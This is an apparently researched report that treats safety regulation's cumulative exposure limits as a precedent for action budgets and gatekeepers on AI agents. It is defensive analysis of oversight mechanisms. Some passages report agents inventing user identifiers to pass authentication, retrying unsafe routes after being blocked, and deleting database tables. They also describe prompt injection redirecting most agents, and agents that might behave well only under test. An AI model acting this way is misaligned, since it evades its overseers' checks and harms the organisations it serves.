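# Cumulative exposure limits in safety regulation as precedent for AI action budgets

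## What is a cumulative exposure limit, and why might AI agents need one?

A cumulative exposure limit caps the total of some measured quantity over a period or a lifetime. Safety regulators use these limits where one event does little damage but many together may do a lot. They limit, for example, the radiation a worker absorbs, the number of flights an engine part is used for, and the pollution that enters a river. A per-event cap limits the size of each dose or discharge, but not how many there can be.

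Truck driving in the United States shows the difference. According to the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, a driver carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. A dispatcher who checked only that rule could schedule the same driver for six 11-hour shifts in a week, since the shifts and the 10-hour rests between them take up 116 of the week's 168 hours. But those shifts total 66 hours of driving, and a separate rule forbids driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 consecutive days, or 70 hours in 8. Under the 60-hour limit, the driver must stop driving five hours into the sixth shift, or sooner if they have also spent time loading, which counts as duty. The last six hours of that shift would be legal if not for the five shifts before it.

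### Agents and gatekeepers

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, for example to search, run programs, send messages or move money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, notes that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly, for instance by hacking a website. The actions that matter most here are external actions, which change something outside the agent, and some of these changes are permanent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, attributes past incidents to tools for irreversible actions such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases.

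People cannot check all of an agent's actions by hand. A single agent may issue thousands of tool calls while its human operator reviews only a handful of decisions (Lotfi and Karim, *Securing Agentic AI*, 2026). Developers therefore add automatic checks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes these as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block, rewrite or escalate it before it executes. A gatekeeper is a checking system that approves or refuses each proposed action before it takes effect.

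Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, proposed a more ambitious gatekeeper that would itself be an AI. It would model the consequences of another AI's behaviour and require a proof that the probability of seriously unsafe results stays below a stated bound. If the proof failed, a more cautious backup controller would take over. The design draws on the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which has a world model (a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. Such a proof could cover a whole course of action, and so could bound the total risk directly. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than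 before, and the programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to mathematical tools for verification.

A simpler gatekeeper checks one action at a time. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from a proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Most of the paper concerns the estimate, which is hard to get right when several theories of the world fit the same data, but one experiment also tests the guardrail with a perfect estimate.

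In that experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain rewards. If a reward exceeded a set level, the device "exploded" and the episode ended. Otherwise the agent continued for up to 25 choices. The researchers gave one of the guardrails the true probability of an explosion for every option. This guardrail kept explosions near zero when its threshold was low enough, but they became frequent at a threshold of 0.1, even though its probabilities were correct. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that 25 actions, each with a 0.1 chance of causing harm, have about a 0.93 chance of causing harm at least once.

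### How small risks compound

The general formula takes three steps. If an action fails with probability p, it passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If n actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose only 1 in 100,000 of the actions a gatekeeper approves does harm. Over 10,000 approved actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (0.99999)^10,000, or about 9.5%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in a million per action, a tenth of the gatekeeper's rate.

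| Number of actions | Chance of at least one failure, at 1 in 100,000 each | Failure chance per action that holds the total to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 63% | about 1 in 10 million |

An operator who wants the 1% can try to improve the gatekeeper, but the improvement quickly becomes hard to verify. By the same formula, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in a million. Stricter thresholds also block useful work. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the most cautious guardrails rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little.

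The other option is to leave the gatekeeper unchanged and limit n, the number of actions. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per action, the chance of at least one failure reaches 1% after about 1,000 actions, so the agent could stop there and wait for someone to review what it has done. This is an action budget, a cumulative limit on what an AI agent or group of agents may do before it must stop or obtain new authority. Its value depends heavily on what happens when the agent stops. If a supervisor renews the budget nine times without reviewing anything, the agent gets its 10,000 actions and the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% again.

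The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is a strong assumption. An agent that has misread its instructions may repeat the same error across many actions. The formula then gives the wrong probability of a failure and doesn't estimate how many failures would occur together.

### When every action is correct

Actions can also break a rule in combination when no single action fails. Lotfi and Karim give two examples. An agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network can lower the priority of public-safety traffic a little at a time. Each change passes its local check, but eventually the network misses its required recovery time. A hospital agent can bring forward several discharges, each of them justified, and breach the total observation time set by a care pathway. Neither case involves an attacker or a faulty decision. Improving p would not help, because the checks cover each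 action separately and not the total.

Designers can remove any action that is plainly dangerous by itself, and a few harmless actions probably remain low in risk when combined. But in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that nobody can be certain of this for thousands or millions of optimised actions. An agent selects such actions for where they lead together, so a long sequence of them has little in common with a series of independent random draws.

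An agent can also keep trying after a refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, cites tests in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after the gatekeeper had blocked the first. The 5% figure is a poor measure of accumulated harm, because the remaining tasks include some that agents simply got wrong. But the results suggest that a gatekeeper that keeps no record of earlier attempts puts no limit on how many times an agent can try.

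Developers have begun to build in that memory. *RATION* (2026), for example, tested access control based on the risk an agent accumulates during a task. The obvious objection is that a budget halts a harmless agent as readily as a dangerous one, just as the 60-hour rule halts a driver who feels wide awake. Defenders of a budget have to show that the harm it prevents outweighs the work it interrupts. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the limit is designed.

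### The parts of a cumulative limit

Every cumulative limit has the same seven parts. The first three are a quantity to count, a size, and a window, which is the period over which exposure adds up before the count restarts. The next two are an account holder, which is the person or thing whose exposure is counted, and a ledger, which is a running record of how much of the limit has been used and how much remains. The last two are a rule for what happens when the limit runs out and a rule for exceptions. The amount of the limit that one event uses is called its charge.

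Contactless payment is useful to compare with truck driving because a bank's computer approves each payment, and reaching the limit triggers a request for new authority. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allowed banks to skip strong authentication, such as a PIN, for contactless payments of up to €50 each, as long as a running total also stayed within a set limit.

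| Part | Drivers' hours | Contactless payments |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Hours on duty | Money spent, or number of payments |
| Size | 60 hours (or 70) | €150, or five payments |
| Window | 7 consecutive days (or 8) | Since the last strong authentication |
| Account holder | The driver | The card |
| Ledger | The driver's duty record | The bank's running count |
| When it runs out | No more driving; 34 hours off duty restarts the count | The customer authenticates again |
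| Exceptions | Bad conditions add up to two hours to a shift, and nothing to the weekly total | Unattended terminals for transport fares and parking |

Small choices in these rows change what a limit permits. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has explained that the contactless limit is either the amount or the number of payments, and not both. A bank that counts payments can therefore let through five of €50, or €250 in all, while a bank that counts money can let through thirty of €5. (Britain has since dropped the requirement: from 19 March 2026, Which? reported, banks there could set their own single and cumulative limits.)

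The choice of account holder matters as much. One example policy in *What Can Be Enforced?* forbids an AI assistant from transferring more than a set sum to any one recipient in a day. The policy keeps a separate account for each recipient, so an assistant could send out a hundred times the cap by paying a hundred recipients. An account for the assistant would catch this, but it would not count transfers made by a second assistant for the same owner. The policy also uses a trusted clock to determine the day, which is sensible because an agent that could change the date could start a new window whenever it wanted.

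### Where such limits already exist

Regulators have applied limits of this kind to people, machines and places. Radiation rules cap a worker's effective dose, which is measured in sieverts. This measure weights radiation by its type and the organs it reaches, so that the total tracks the risk of cancer. Rules on workplace chemicals and noise cap a worker's exposure over a shift, often with a separate limit for short peaks. Drivers' hours rules count time on duty towards a limit and let drivers regain hours by resting.

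Metal fatigue can crack an aircraft part after many repetitions of a load that the part easily bears once. Operators therefore count flight cycles, each consisting of one take-off and landing, and retire certain parts at a life limit regardless of their condition. Pollution rules may cap the total amount of pollution entering a river or the air and divide that amount among the sources. Some schemes divide it into allowances that holders can save or sell.

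Aviation also uses a target for risk per flight hour. Designers must show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable in each hour of flight. This target is a rate rather than a budget, so an aircraft that has flown 10,000 hours has used up none of it, even though the chance of at least one failure grows with the hours flown. A gatekeeper that holds each of an agent's actions to the same threshold applies the same kind of limit, and the chance of at least one failure likewise grows with the number of actions.

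## Which AI action budgets have been proposed, and what did tests show?

The simplest action budgets count one familiar unit. Credit card limits cap money, cloud quotas cap computing resources, and trading firms cap the size of a trader's position. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) observe in *The Irreversibility Budget* that each of these caps covers a single known unit, whereas a group of AI agents can cause many kinds of loss.

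*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies a cap of this sort to an agent's running costs. The system adds up the cost of each action and allows only actions that keep the total within a set budget. An agent could still use up the budget and leave no usable work, so the design also makes it save recoverable output. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes separate budgets for money, risk and human attention, but only as a conceptual formula whose weights each organisation would choose.

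An agent can delete a database for a fraction of a cent, so running costs are a poor measure of harm. Several recent proposals therefore count each action against a budget according to the damage that action might do.

### Charging for the loss that remains

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge each action for the loss that would remain after every available refund, cancellation or repair. Nobody knows that loss in advance, so they set the charge at a high quantile of its possible values. For example, the remaining loss should exceed a charge set at the 95th percentile only 5% of the time.

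In the main example, a company's agents buy from suppliers. The company can recover 75% of a purchase's value on average, but recovery varies, and the budget counts the 95th percentile of the loss, which is 52%. A $15,000 purchase therefore takes $7,800 from the budget, although the average loss is only $3,750.

A service outside the agent's control sets how much of the budget each action uses, based on the specifications of the tool that the agent calls. A registry classifies each call by action type. If the registry can't identify the action, the service applies the highest amount among the types that might fit.

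Each charge counts against three ledgers. One belongs to the agent, one to the workflow (the larger job that the agent is part of) and one to the tenant (the organisation that owns the agents). The system updates them in up to three steps:

1. **Reserve.** Before the action takes place, the system checks whether all three ledgers have room for the charge. If they do, it sets the amount aside in each. If any of them lacks room, it refuses the action.
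2. **Confirm.** When the action takes effect, the reserved amount becomes spent.
3. **Cancel.** If the agent abandons the action, or someone successfully reverses it, the system returns the charge.

The check and the reservation happen as one indivisible operation, so two agents acting at the same moment cannot both use the last of the budget. When the budget runs out, a separate authority can still approve an action, but it is charged to an audited exception account instead of the ordinary budget.

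### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent had its own rate limit and could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, and the company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss in total. The agents bought little for most of the 1,000 time steps, but a supplier's price alert made all of them much more likely to buy for 50 steps. Under these settings, the alert would lead to about 125 proposed purchases on average, compared with about 24 in all other steps combined.

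Across 300 runs, checks on individual purchases approved every purchase, and losses always exceeded the tolerance, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged about 48% of it.

The researchers then varied the number of agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000. Checks on individual purchases were enough to keep losses within the tolerance for ten agents. With 1,000 agents, losses under those checks reached 48 times the tolerance, while the budget still kept them to about 0.48 times the tolerance.

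Both numbers follow from the simulation's set-up. With twenty times as many agents, the total was about twenty times as large (20 × 2.4 = 48). The 0.48 is roughly the average loss of 25% divided by the charge of 52%, which is what a fully spent budget should produce. The simulation shows clearly how a shared limit works, but it isn't evidence of how often real agents would overspend.

A company could instead watch its actual losses and halt every agent once losses reach the tolerance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested this kind of circuit breaker. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, because the breaker could respond only after a purchase had gone through. When the information arrived 50 steps late, a delay as long as the burst of buying, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, which is hardly better than having no breaker.

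### The work a budget refuses

A budget equal to the tolerance let through all the routine purchases before the price alert, but only 14% of the purchases during the burst. Some of the refused purchases may have been good, since buying immediately was a sensible response for each agent on its own. The burst also used up the budget, so later routine purchases had to wait for the next window.

Raising the limit helps with this but weakens the protection. With the budget set at twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Separate limits for each workflow worked better. In a test where one workflow misbehaved, limiting its share of the budget raised the work completed by a well-behaved workflow on the same budget from 48% to 89%.

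Human approval also helped. An authority that could approve 50 extra actions per window restored the flow of work after a burst to 93%, but added $75,000 in exposure. The study counts only unapproved losses as overdraws, so it excludes this amount. That is reasonable if the authority examines each request, but an authority that approved everything would also have no overdraws recorded.

Resetting the budget with each new window creates another weakness. When an attacker spread a campaign over three windows, 72% of it got through. A single ledger covering the whole period did not solve the problem, because it either shut down ordinary work or made no difference.

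### When the charges are wrong

The ledgers guarantee only that total charges stay within the budget. Actual losses stay within the tolerance only if the charges are high enough, and in several simulated cases they were too low.

| Condition | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct amount | 32% |
| Final payments misclassified as refundable | 77% |
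| A shared trigger cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same trigger, with charges corrected five steps late | 39% |

When charges were set at four times the correct amount, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, measured by value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring on the high side because an operator would soon notice the blocked purchases, but would have no warning that charges were too low until losses occurred.

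The shared trigger is the most serious problem for the proposal, because it makes adding up separate charges unsafe even when every agent is honest and every purchase is classified correctly. If many agents have to cancel similar orders at once, for instance, each may recover less than it would have alone. In the simulation, the average loss rose to 75% of a purchase's value, while the charge stayed at 52%. A budget spent entirely on such purchases would lose about 1.4 times the tolerance on average, even though every ledger's total would be within its limit. Correcting the charges ten steps after the trigger was no better than never correcting them.

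To see whether real agents respond to shared triggers, the researchers examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench covers customer service tasks, and AgentDojo tests prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. In τ-bench, the task largely determined which external actions an agent took. In AgentDojo, a single planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of runs on average, even though the agents had different tasks.

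The τ-bench result is weak evidence of danger, since competent agents ought to do the same thing when they get the same request. The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence, because one hostile message redirected most of a group of agents. Neither benchmark measures how much money a company would recover afterwards, so the fall in recovery remains an assumption.

### Prices set by an insurance contract

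Mohammadi and Bindschaedler leave open how to calculate good charges. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses a method from insurance. Before the agent starts, a contract fixes a reserve and names a safe default for each type of risky action. The default for deleting a database table, for example, is to record the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The charge for each action is based on how much riskier the action is than its default, plus a margin for error.

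A program calculates the toll from the contract's rules, so the same request in the same circumstances always has the same toll. If the toll exceeds the reserve, the program carries out the safe default or refers the request to a person. The toll stays deducted from the reserve even if the action does no harm.

In a companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Chen proves that this keeps the total risk within the reserve if each toll is at least as large as the action's true extra risk. The program allows an action only if its toll fits in what remains of the reserve, so the tolls, and therefore the true risks, can't add up to more than the original reserve.

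The condition is difficult to meet without raising the tolls. *Insuring Every Action* allows a small total probability that any toll is too low and divides it equally among the actions. If that total is 5% and the agent takes 100 actions, each toll can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too low. With the higher tolls this requires, the agent will often run out of reserve well before its actual losses would justify stopping it.

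Chen also proves that an agent can't save money by splitting an action into smaller ones, as long as they all count towards the same account. The toll depends on the running total. If Φ(E) is the toll due on a total exposure of E, an action that raises the total from E₁ to E₂ costs:

Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)

When an agent takes several actions in a row, the intermediate terms cancel out, so the combined charge depends only on the first and last totals. One of Chen's rules charges nothing for the first $50 and 1.5 units for each dollar above it. It charges 675 units for a $500 refund and the same for ten $50 coupons, because the first coupon adds nothing and the other nine add 75 units each. The proof no longer applies if the agent can open a second account, where the total would start again from zero.

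For the main test, Chen recorded 360 runs in which three language models proposed changes to a database, and replayed them with different reserves. With 5,250 units, there were no losses. With 6,500 units, 53% of the runs deleted a table and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 without controls. A single deletion used roughly 6,400 units, so a reserve had to be smaller than that to block it.

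A live test with 150 runs showed that the choice of model also matters. A reserve of 500 units prevented all losses, as it had to given the number of units assigned to each action. After the program refused a request, the models proposed an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further actions that would have used units, depending on the model and the task. With a reserve of 6,500 units, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two.

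Chen's refund simulation compares a budget directly with a limit on each action. The per-action limit let through 75% of what the agent asked to do, weighted by the authority each action carried, and the average loss was $287. A budget with a reserve of 700 units let through 77%, and the average loss was $147. This favours the budget, but the simulation had only five customer service scenarios.

### Budgets measured in probability

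Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, which limits the probability of catastrophe over a whole task for agents that create other agents to help them. For each dangerous action, a controller outside these agents deducts from their shared budget an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause a catastrophe. If the budget is 5% and the bound for each action is 1%, the agents can take five such actions in total.

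Wang proves that the total probability then stays within the budget, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Unlike the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, this rule doesn't require the failures to be independent, so it holds even when failures share a trigger.

But each bound must account for everything known when the controller approves the action, including why the agents chose it. Suppose half of the possible actions are harmless and half have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that reports a 1% risk for every action is right on average. But if the agents tend to propose the riskier actions, those that reach the controller may all carry the 2% risk. Wang suggests some starting points for estimating the bounds but has no tested method.

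The proposal's other main feature is that the controller charges the budget for a helper only when the helper receives authority to act outside its sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't cause the catastrophe in question. In 200,000 simulated episodes, this let an agent compare 14 candidate solutions instead of 5, because only the one it used counted against the budget. The results were 5.75% better, although the quality scores and budget charges were invented for the simulation.

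Wang's model also shows what can happen when agents pass on their authority. If each authorised agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and authorises 0.6 others on average, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.2%. If each authorises 1.4 others, the chance is 52%. Making each agent 500 times safer lowers the second figure only to 51%, because about half of these chains of agents never stop growing. Real chains eventually end, so the model exaggerates the problem, but it still gives a good reason to limit how authority spreads, even if each agent is very reliable.

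In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide a risk budget among an AI system's training data, hardware and model. An organisation sets a limit for each part. A monitor then estimates the risk from each part, using only the system's inputs and actions, and intervenes if an estimate is too high. For example, it might restrict the system's tools or require human approval.

The system doesn't use up this budget as it acts, so the risk from the model could stay just below the limit for a year without reducing what is allowed the next day. In that respect, CENTRY resembles aviation's target for risk per flight hour more than an action budget.

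The chance of breaking a limit does accumulate, and Banerjee and Raju spread the total they allow over time. To keep the total below 5% for three parts over 100 steps, they could allow each part a 1 in 6,000 chance at each step. Their proof of the overall guarantee assumes that the monitor estimates these chances accurately and always has an effective intervention available. The division into three parts is a practical convention. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which part is responsible for a risk. That would make it hard to check whether the monitor had counted the risk against the right part.

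### Counting actions

Osogami proposes a limit on the number of consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement. Each counted action would count equally, and the limit might cover only actions with effects outside the agent. Regulators would raise the limit gradually, allowing sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk.

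Under this plan, the developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, a proposed limit, and evidence that sequences shorter than the limit are safe. A regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent to be used. On reaching the limit, the agent would have to stop or continue only under close human supervision.

Osogami prefers this to a limit on the computing power used in training, because agents now gain much of their ability from reasoning after training. Actions are also easier to observe than the state of the world they affect. Osogami argues for the limit without experiments and doesn't suggest a value for T.

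Evidence from shorter sequences may be less reassuring than it seems. Osogami warns that an agent might recognise a test and behave well, or act harmlessly until a chosen date. If so, a perfect record over 999 actions would reveal little about the thousandth. Developers would also define what counts as an action, which gives them some control over how strict the limit is. Osogami also has no solution for separate agents that work towards the same result without coordinating.

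*RATION* provides evidence from real language models. Its system counts an agent's tool calls, how many of them change data or contact third parties, and how much text the model processes. It sets a limit for each from earlier runs of similar tasks, normally at the 95th percentile. It also enforces any total limit the user states, such as three emails.

The researchers added these rules in stages and measured how often prompt injection attacks succeeded. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, 53.7% of attacks succeeded with no defence. Rules for single actions, taken from the user's request, reduced this to 22.4%. Adding the user's totals reduced it to 9.1%, a list of permitted tools to 5.9%, and the limits based on earlier runs to 1.4%. That last step also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed while under attack, from 63.6% to 57.3%.

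The cumulative rules were less effective on the telecoms tasks of another benchmark, DTap. The user's totals reduced successful attacks from 17.2% to 14.7%, and the limits based on earlier runs did not change the 6.4% of attacks that still succeeded under the other rules. Totals probably help most when an attack needs many actions, since a single harmful call may not exceed any total.

The limits based on earlier runs are also soft. When an agent reaches one, the system holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and then raises the limit by half. After five of these increases, the limit is about 7.6 times its original value, so an agent that keeps trying can eventually get past any of these limits unless another rule stops it.

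## What do exposure limits count, and what could an AI budget count?

Regulators usually count a surrogate, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm they want to prevent, because the harm itself can appear too late for a limit to respond to it. A cancer due to radiation, for example, may appear decades after the exposure. A trucker's hours on duty stand in for fatigue, and an aircraft part's flight cycles stand in for the growth of cracks. Radiation protection uses an unusually elaborate surrogate, with several steps between the physical exposure and the number in a worker's record.

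### From absorbed energy to a dosimeter reading

The calculation starts with the absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (joules per kilogram). The same absorbed dose can do different amounts of harm depending on the type of radiation and the organ exposed, so the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) sets weights for both. The current weights date from ICRP Publication 103 (2007).

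Gamma rays and electrons have a radiation weight of 1, protons 2 and alpha particles 20. Multiplying an organ's absorbed dose by the radiation weight gives its equivalent dose, in sieverts. Each organ also has a tissue weight for its share of the total harm from cancer and heritable disease. The lungs and the stomach have 0.12 each, the thyroid 0.04 and the skin 0.01, and the weights for the whole body add up to 1. Effective dose combines the two:

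effective dose = sum over all organs of (tissue weight × equivalent dose)

Suppose a worker's lungs absorb 1 milligray from inhaled alpha emitters, and no other organ absorbs anything. The equivalent dose to the lungs is 20 × 1 = 20 millisieverts (mSv), and the effective dose is 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 mSv. If the lungs absorbed 1 milligray from gamma rays instead, the effective dose would be only 0.12 mSv, and if every organ did, it would be 1 mSv.

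These weights are deliberately rough. The ICRP chose the radiation weights by judgement from a wide range of experiments, and averaged its tissue weights over both sexes and all ages. In *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021) call effective dose an approximate indicator of possible risk, because risk varies with age, sex and population. They still defend a single scale for all workers as practical and fair.

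Nobody can measure effective dose in a living person. Doing so would take an autopsy, according to slides from the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2023). Workers instead wear a personal dosimeter, a small device on the trunk that estimates the dose 10 millimetres deep in the soft tissue beneath it. The ICRP accepts this reading as a substitute for effective dose if the dose is low and the radiation reaches the whole body evenly.

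According to *Dose Equivalents* (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2017), a worker's body partly shields the dosimeter from radiation arriving from behind, so the dosimeter reads lower than a survey meter would when radiation comes from all directions.

A dosimeter also can't measure the dose from material that a worker has inhaled or swallowed. Specialists estimate the intake from body scans or urine samples, then use a model to convert it into a dose. Some materials irradiate the body for years, so the ICRP's method counts all the dose an adult is expected to receive over 50 years in the year of intake. *Dose of record Hp (10)*, an entry in ICRPaedia, an online guide to ICRP terms, defines a worker's official dose as the dosimeter reading plus this calculated internal dose. An AI budget could also count delayed harm when the agent acts. If an agent signs a three-year contract, for example,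 the budget could count the whole commitment on the day of signing.

### Exchange rates, and what happens when they change

The radiation weights put different kinds of radiation on a common scale, so one milligray from alpha particles counts as much as twenty from gamma rays. In climate policy, governments similarly convert each greenhouse gas into tonnes of CO2-equivalent by comparing the warming from one tonne of it with the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide.

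A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide when its warming is measured over 100 years, but about 80 over 20 years, because methane traps a lot of heat and then breaks down fairly quickly. Scientists can calculate both figures, but the calculations don't show which period matters more. Governments agreed to use 100 years in their official reports, and that agreement lets them compare totals.

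Exchange rates also change as evidence improves. The ICRP once gave protons a weight of 5, and Publication 103 reduced it to 2. If a worker received 1 milligray from protons across the whole body before the change and the same again after it, the first exposure would be recorded as 5 mSv and the second as 2 mSv.

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting nuclear sites choose among several approved methods of calculating dose, so one worker's record could mix old and new weights. For such cases, the proposal relies on an earlier ICRP rule to add the doses without correcting them, except that doses based on non-ICRP weights should be left out. The worker in the example would have a total of 7 mSv, compared with 10 mSv under the old weight alone and 4 mSv under the new one. Under the proposal, a site with a custom method would have to justify how it keeps track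 of doses based on non-ICRP weights.

This rule is crude but sensible, because it spares employers from reopening decades of records and workers from discovering that a past year now exceeds the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the dose limits themselves would not change. As a side effect, then, a site that adopts a lower weight gets more room under the same limit.

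Greenhouse gas accounts follow the opposite rule. When the agreed rate for methane rose from 21 to 25 and later to 28, governments recalculated their emissions for earlier years. They could do this because they had kept the tonnes of each gas as well as the converted totals.

The operator of an AI budget will face the same choice whenever they learn that a type of action is more harmful than its charge reflects. With a daily budget, they can apply the new charge from the next day, but a budget that covers a year or an agent's lifetime needs a rule for the old entries. The operator can recalculate those entries only if the ledger has kept the original facts, such as which tool the agent called and with what instructions. In its proposal, the NRC similarly expects sites to document their methods well enough for an inspector to reconstruct a dose.

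### Four tests for a unit

A good surrogate has to be easy to measure at the time of exposure. It also has to track the harm, or people will stay within the limit and still get hurt. Effective dose tracks the harm but isn't easy to measure at the time of exposure, so radiation protection also needs the dosimeter.

The person under the limit should not be able to alter the measurement easily. Dosimeters are weak on this point because a worker can leave one in a locker. Finally, the unit should mean the same thing everywhere. Slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explain that radiation protection achieves this by having laboratories maintain primary standards for the basic physical quantities and workplaces measure with calibrated dosimeters.

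The table applies these tests to five units that an AI budget could count.

| Unit | Cheap to measure in time? | Tracks harm? | Hard for the agent to alter? | Same everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of external actions | Yes | Only if the actions are similar | No, if one call can do many things | Needs a shared definition of an action |
| Tokens or running time | Yes | Hardly | Partly | No, it varies between models |
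| Money at risk | Yes, for payments | Financial harm only | Yes, if the payment service reports it | Yes |
| Loss remaining after recovery | Needs an estimate made in advance | Well, if the estimate is good | Yes, if someone else sets the charge | Not yet |
| Upper bound on the chance of harm | No | Well in theory | Uncertain | Needs a shared definition of harm |

Two hypothetical actions show why it matters what an AI budget counts. An agent working for a clinic spends an hour comparing suppliers and then orders $15,000 of equipment, which the clinic can return for a $300 fee. Later the agent attaches the wrong file to an email and sends the medical records of 5,000 patients to a stranger. Each is one external action. The order takes far more tokens, time and money than the email, even though the clinic can return the equipment but cannot undo the disclosure.

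### Counting actions, tokens and money

A count of actions is the easiest limit to explain and works well for an agent with a narrow job. If a clinic's agent only sends appointment reminders, 200 messages a day is a reasonable limit. A count works badly for an agent with many tools. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that a cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract would use the same amount of the budget. An agent can also bundle its work into fewer actions, for instance by running one script that sends a thousand messages.

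Tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, are even easier to count, and they are a fair measure of computing cost. But an agent uses them mostly to read and reason, so a tight token limit could discourage it from checking its work before it acts. Chen's system doesn't charge for internal reasoning. It charges for an action only if the action changes something outside the agent that the contract covers, such as a bank balance or a database, and the agent can't reverse the change by itself, immediately and for free.

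Money at risk is a better unit for purchases, but face value overstates the possible loss when the buyer could recover some of the money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated agents making both refundable and final purchases. A budget that counted the likely loss after refunds for each type of purchase let agents buy 1.8 times as much, by value, as a cap on face value did. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike. An operator whose agents make only one kind of purchase would therefore gain little from a more complicated unit.

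Adding up money also protects against splitting. In another of their tests, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into payments small enough that the individual checks let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the payments were.

### Loss remaining after recovery

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's irreversibility budget charges each action for the loss left after every refund or repair. This charge comes closest to measuring harm directly, but it is hard to estimate for actions without a price. An alternative is to sort actions into types and give each type a charge, much as the ICRP gives each kind of radiation a weight.

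*Revisable by Design* (2026) offers a simple starting point by sorting actions into four types: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can be remedied only at some loss, and those that can't be remedied. An agent can avoid the loss from the last two types only before it acts, because a better model or plan can't remove the loss afterward.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied a five-class version to 536 tools that agents can use. They put 62.1% of the tools in the lowest class, which covers tools that only read, and 21.5% in the highest, which includes any tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders. The instructions an agent gives a tool can change the class, and the system puts any call it doesn't recognise in the highest class.

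Their conditions for a full reversal are that someone saved the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In tests with real files and databases, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits that a colleague had made since, and deleting a table that the agent had created removed a row that someone else had added. The loss from undoing an action can therefore grow after the action is charged to the budget.

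The classes are also far from a standard unit. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The ratings matched the original class for only 75 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. This doesn't establish which set of classes was right, but two operators working from the same definitions could evidently deduct quite different amounts from a budget for the same tool.

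Radiation weights are based on decades of experiments, while the charges in an AI budget have no comparable evidence. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would check the charges against settlement receipts, which show how much money came back. That could work within months for purchases, but it would work less well for rare disasters, which leave few receipts.

### An upper bound on the chance of harm

A verifier could in principle avoid these classes by calculating each action's probability of causing harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a reliable upper bound on that probability as a form of safety guarantee. An action budget could then add up the bounds.

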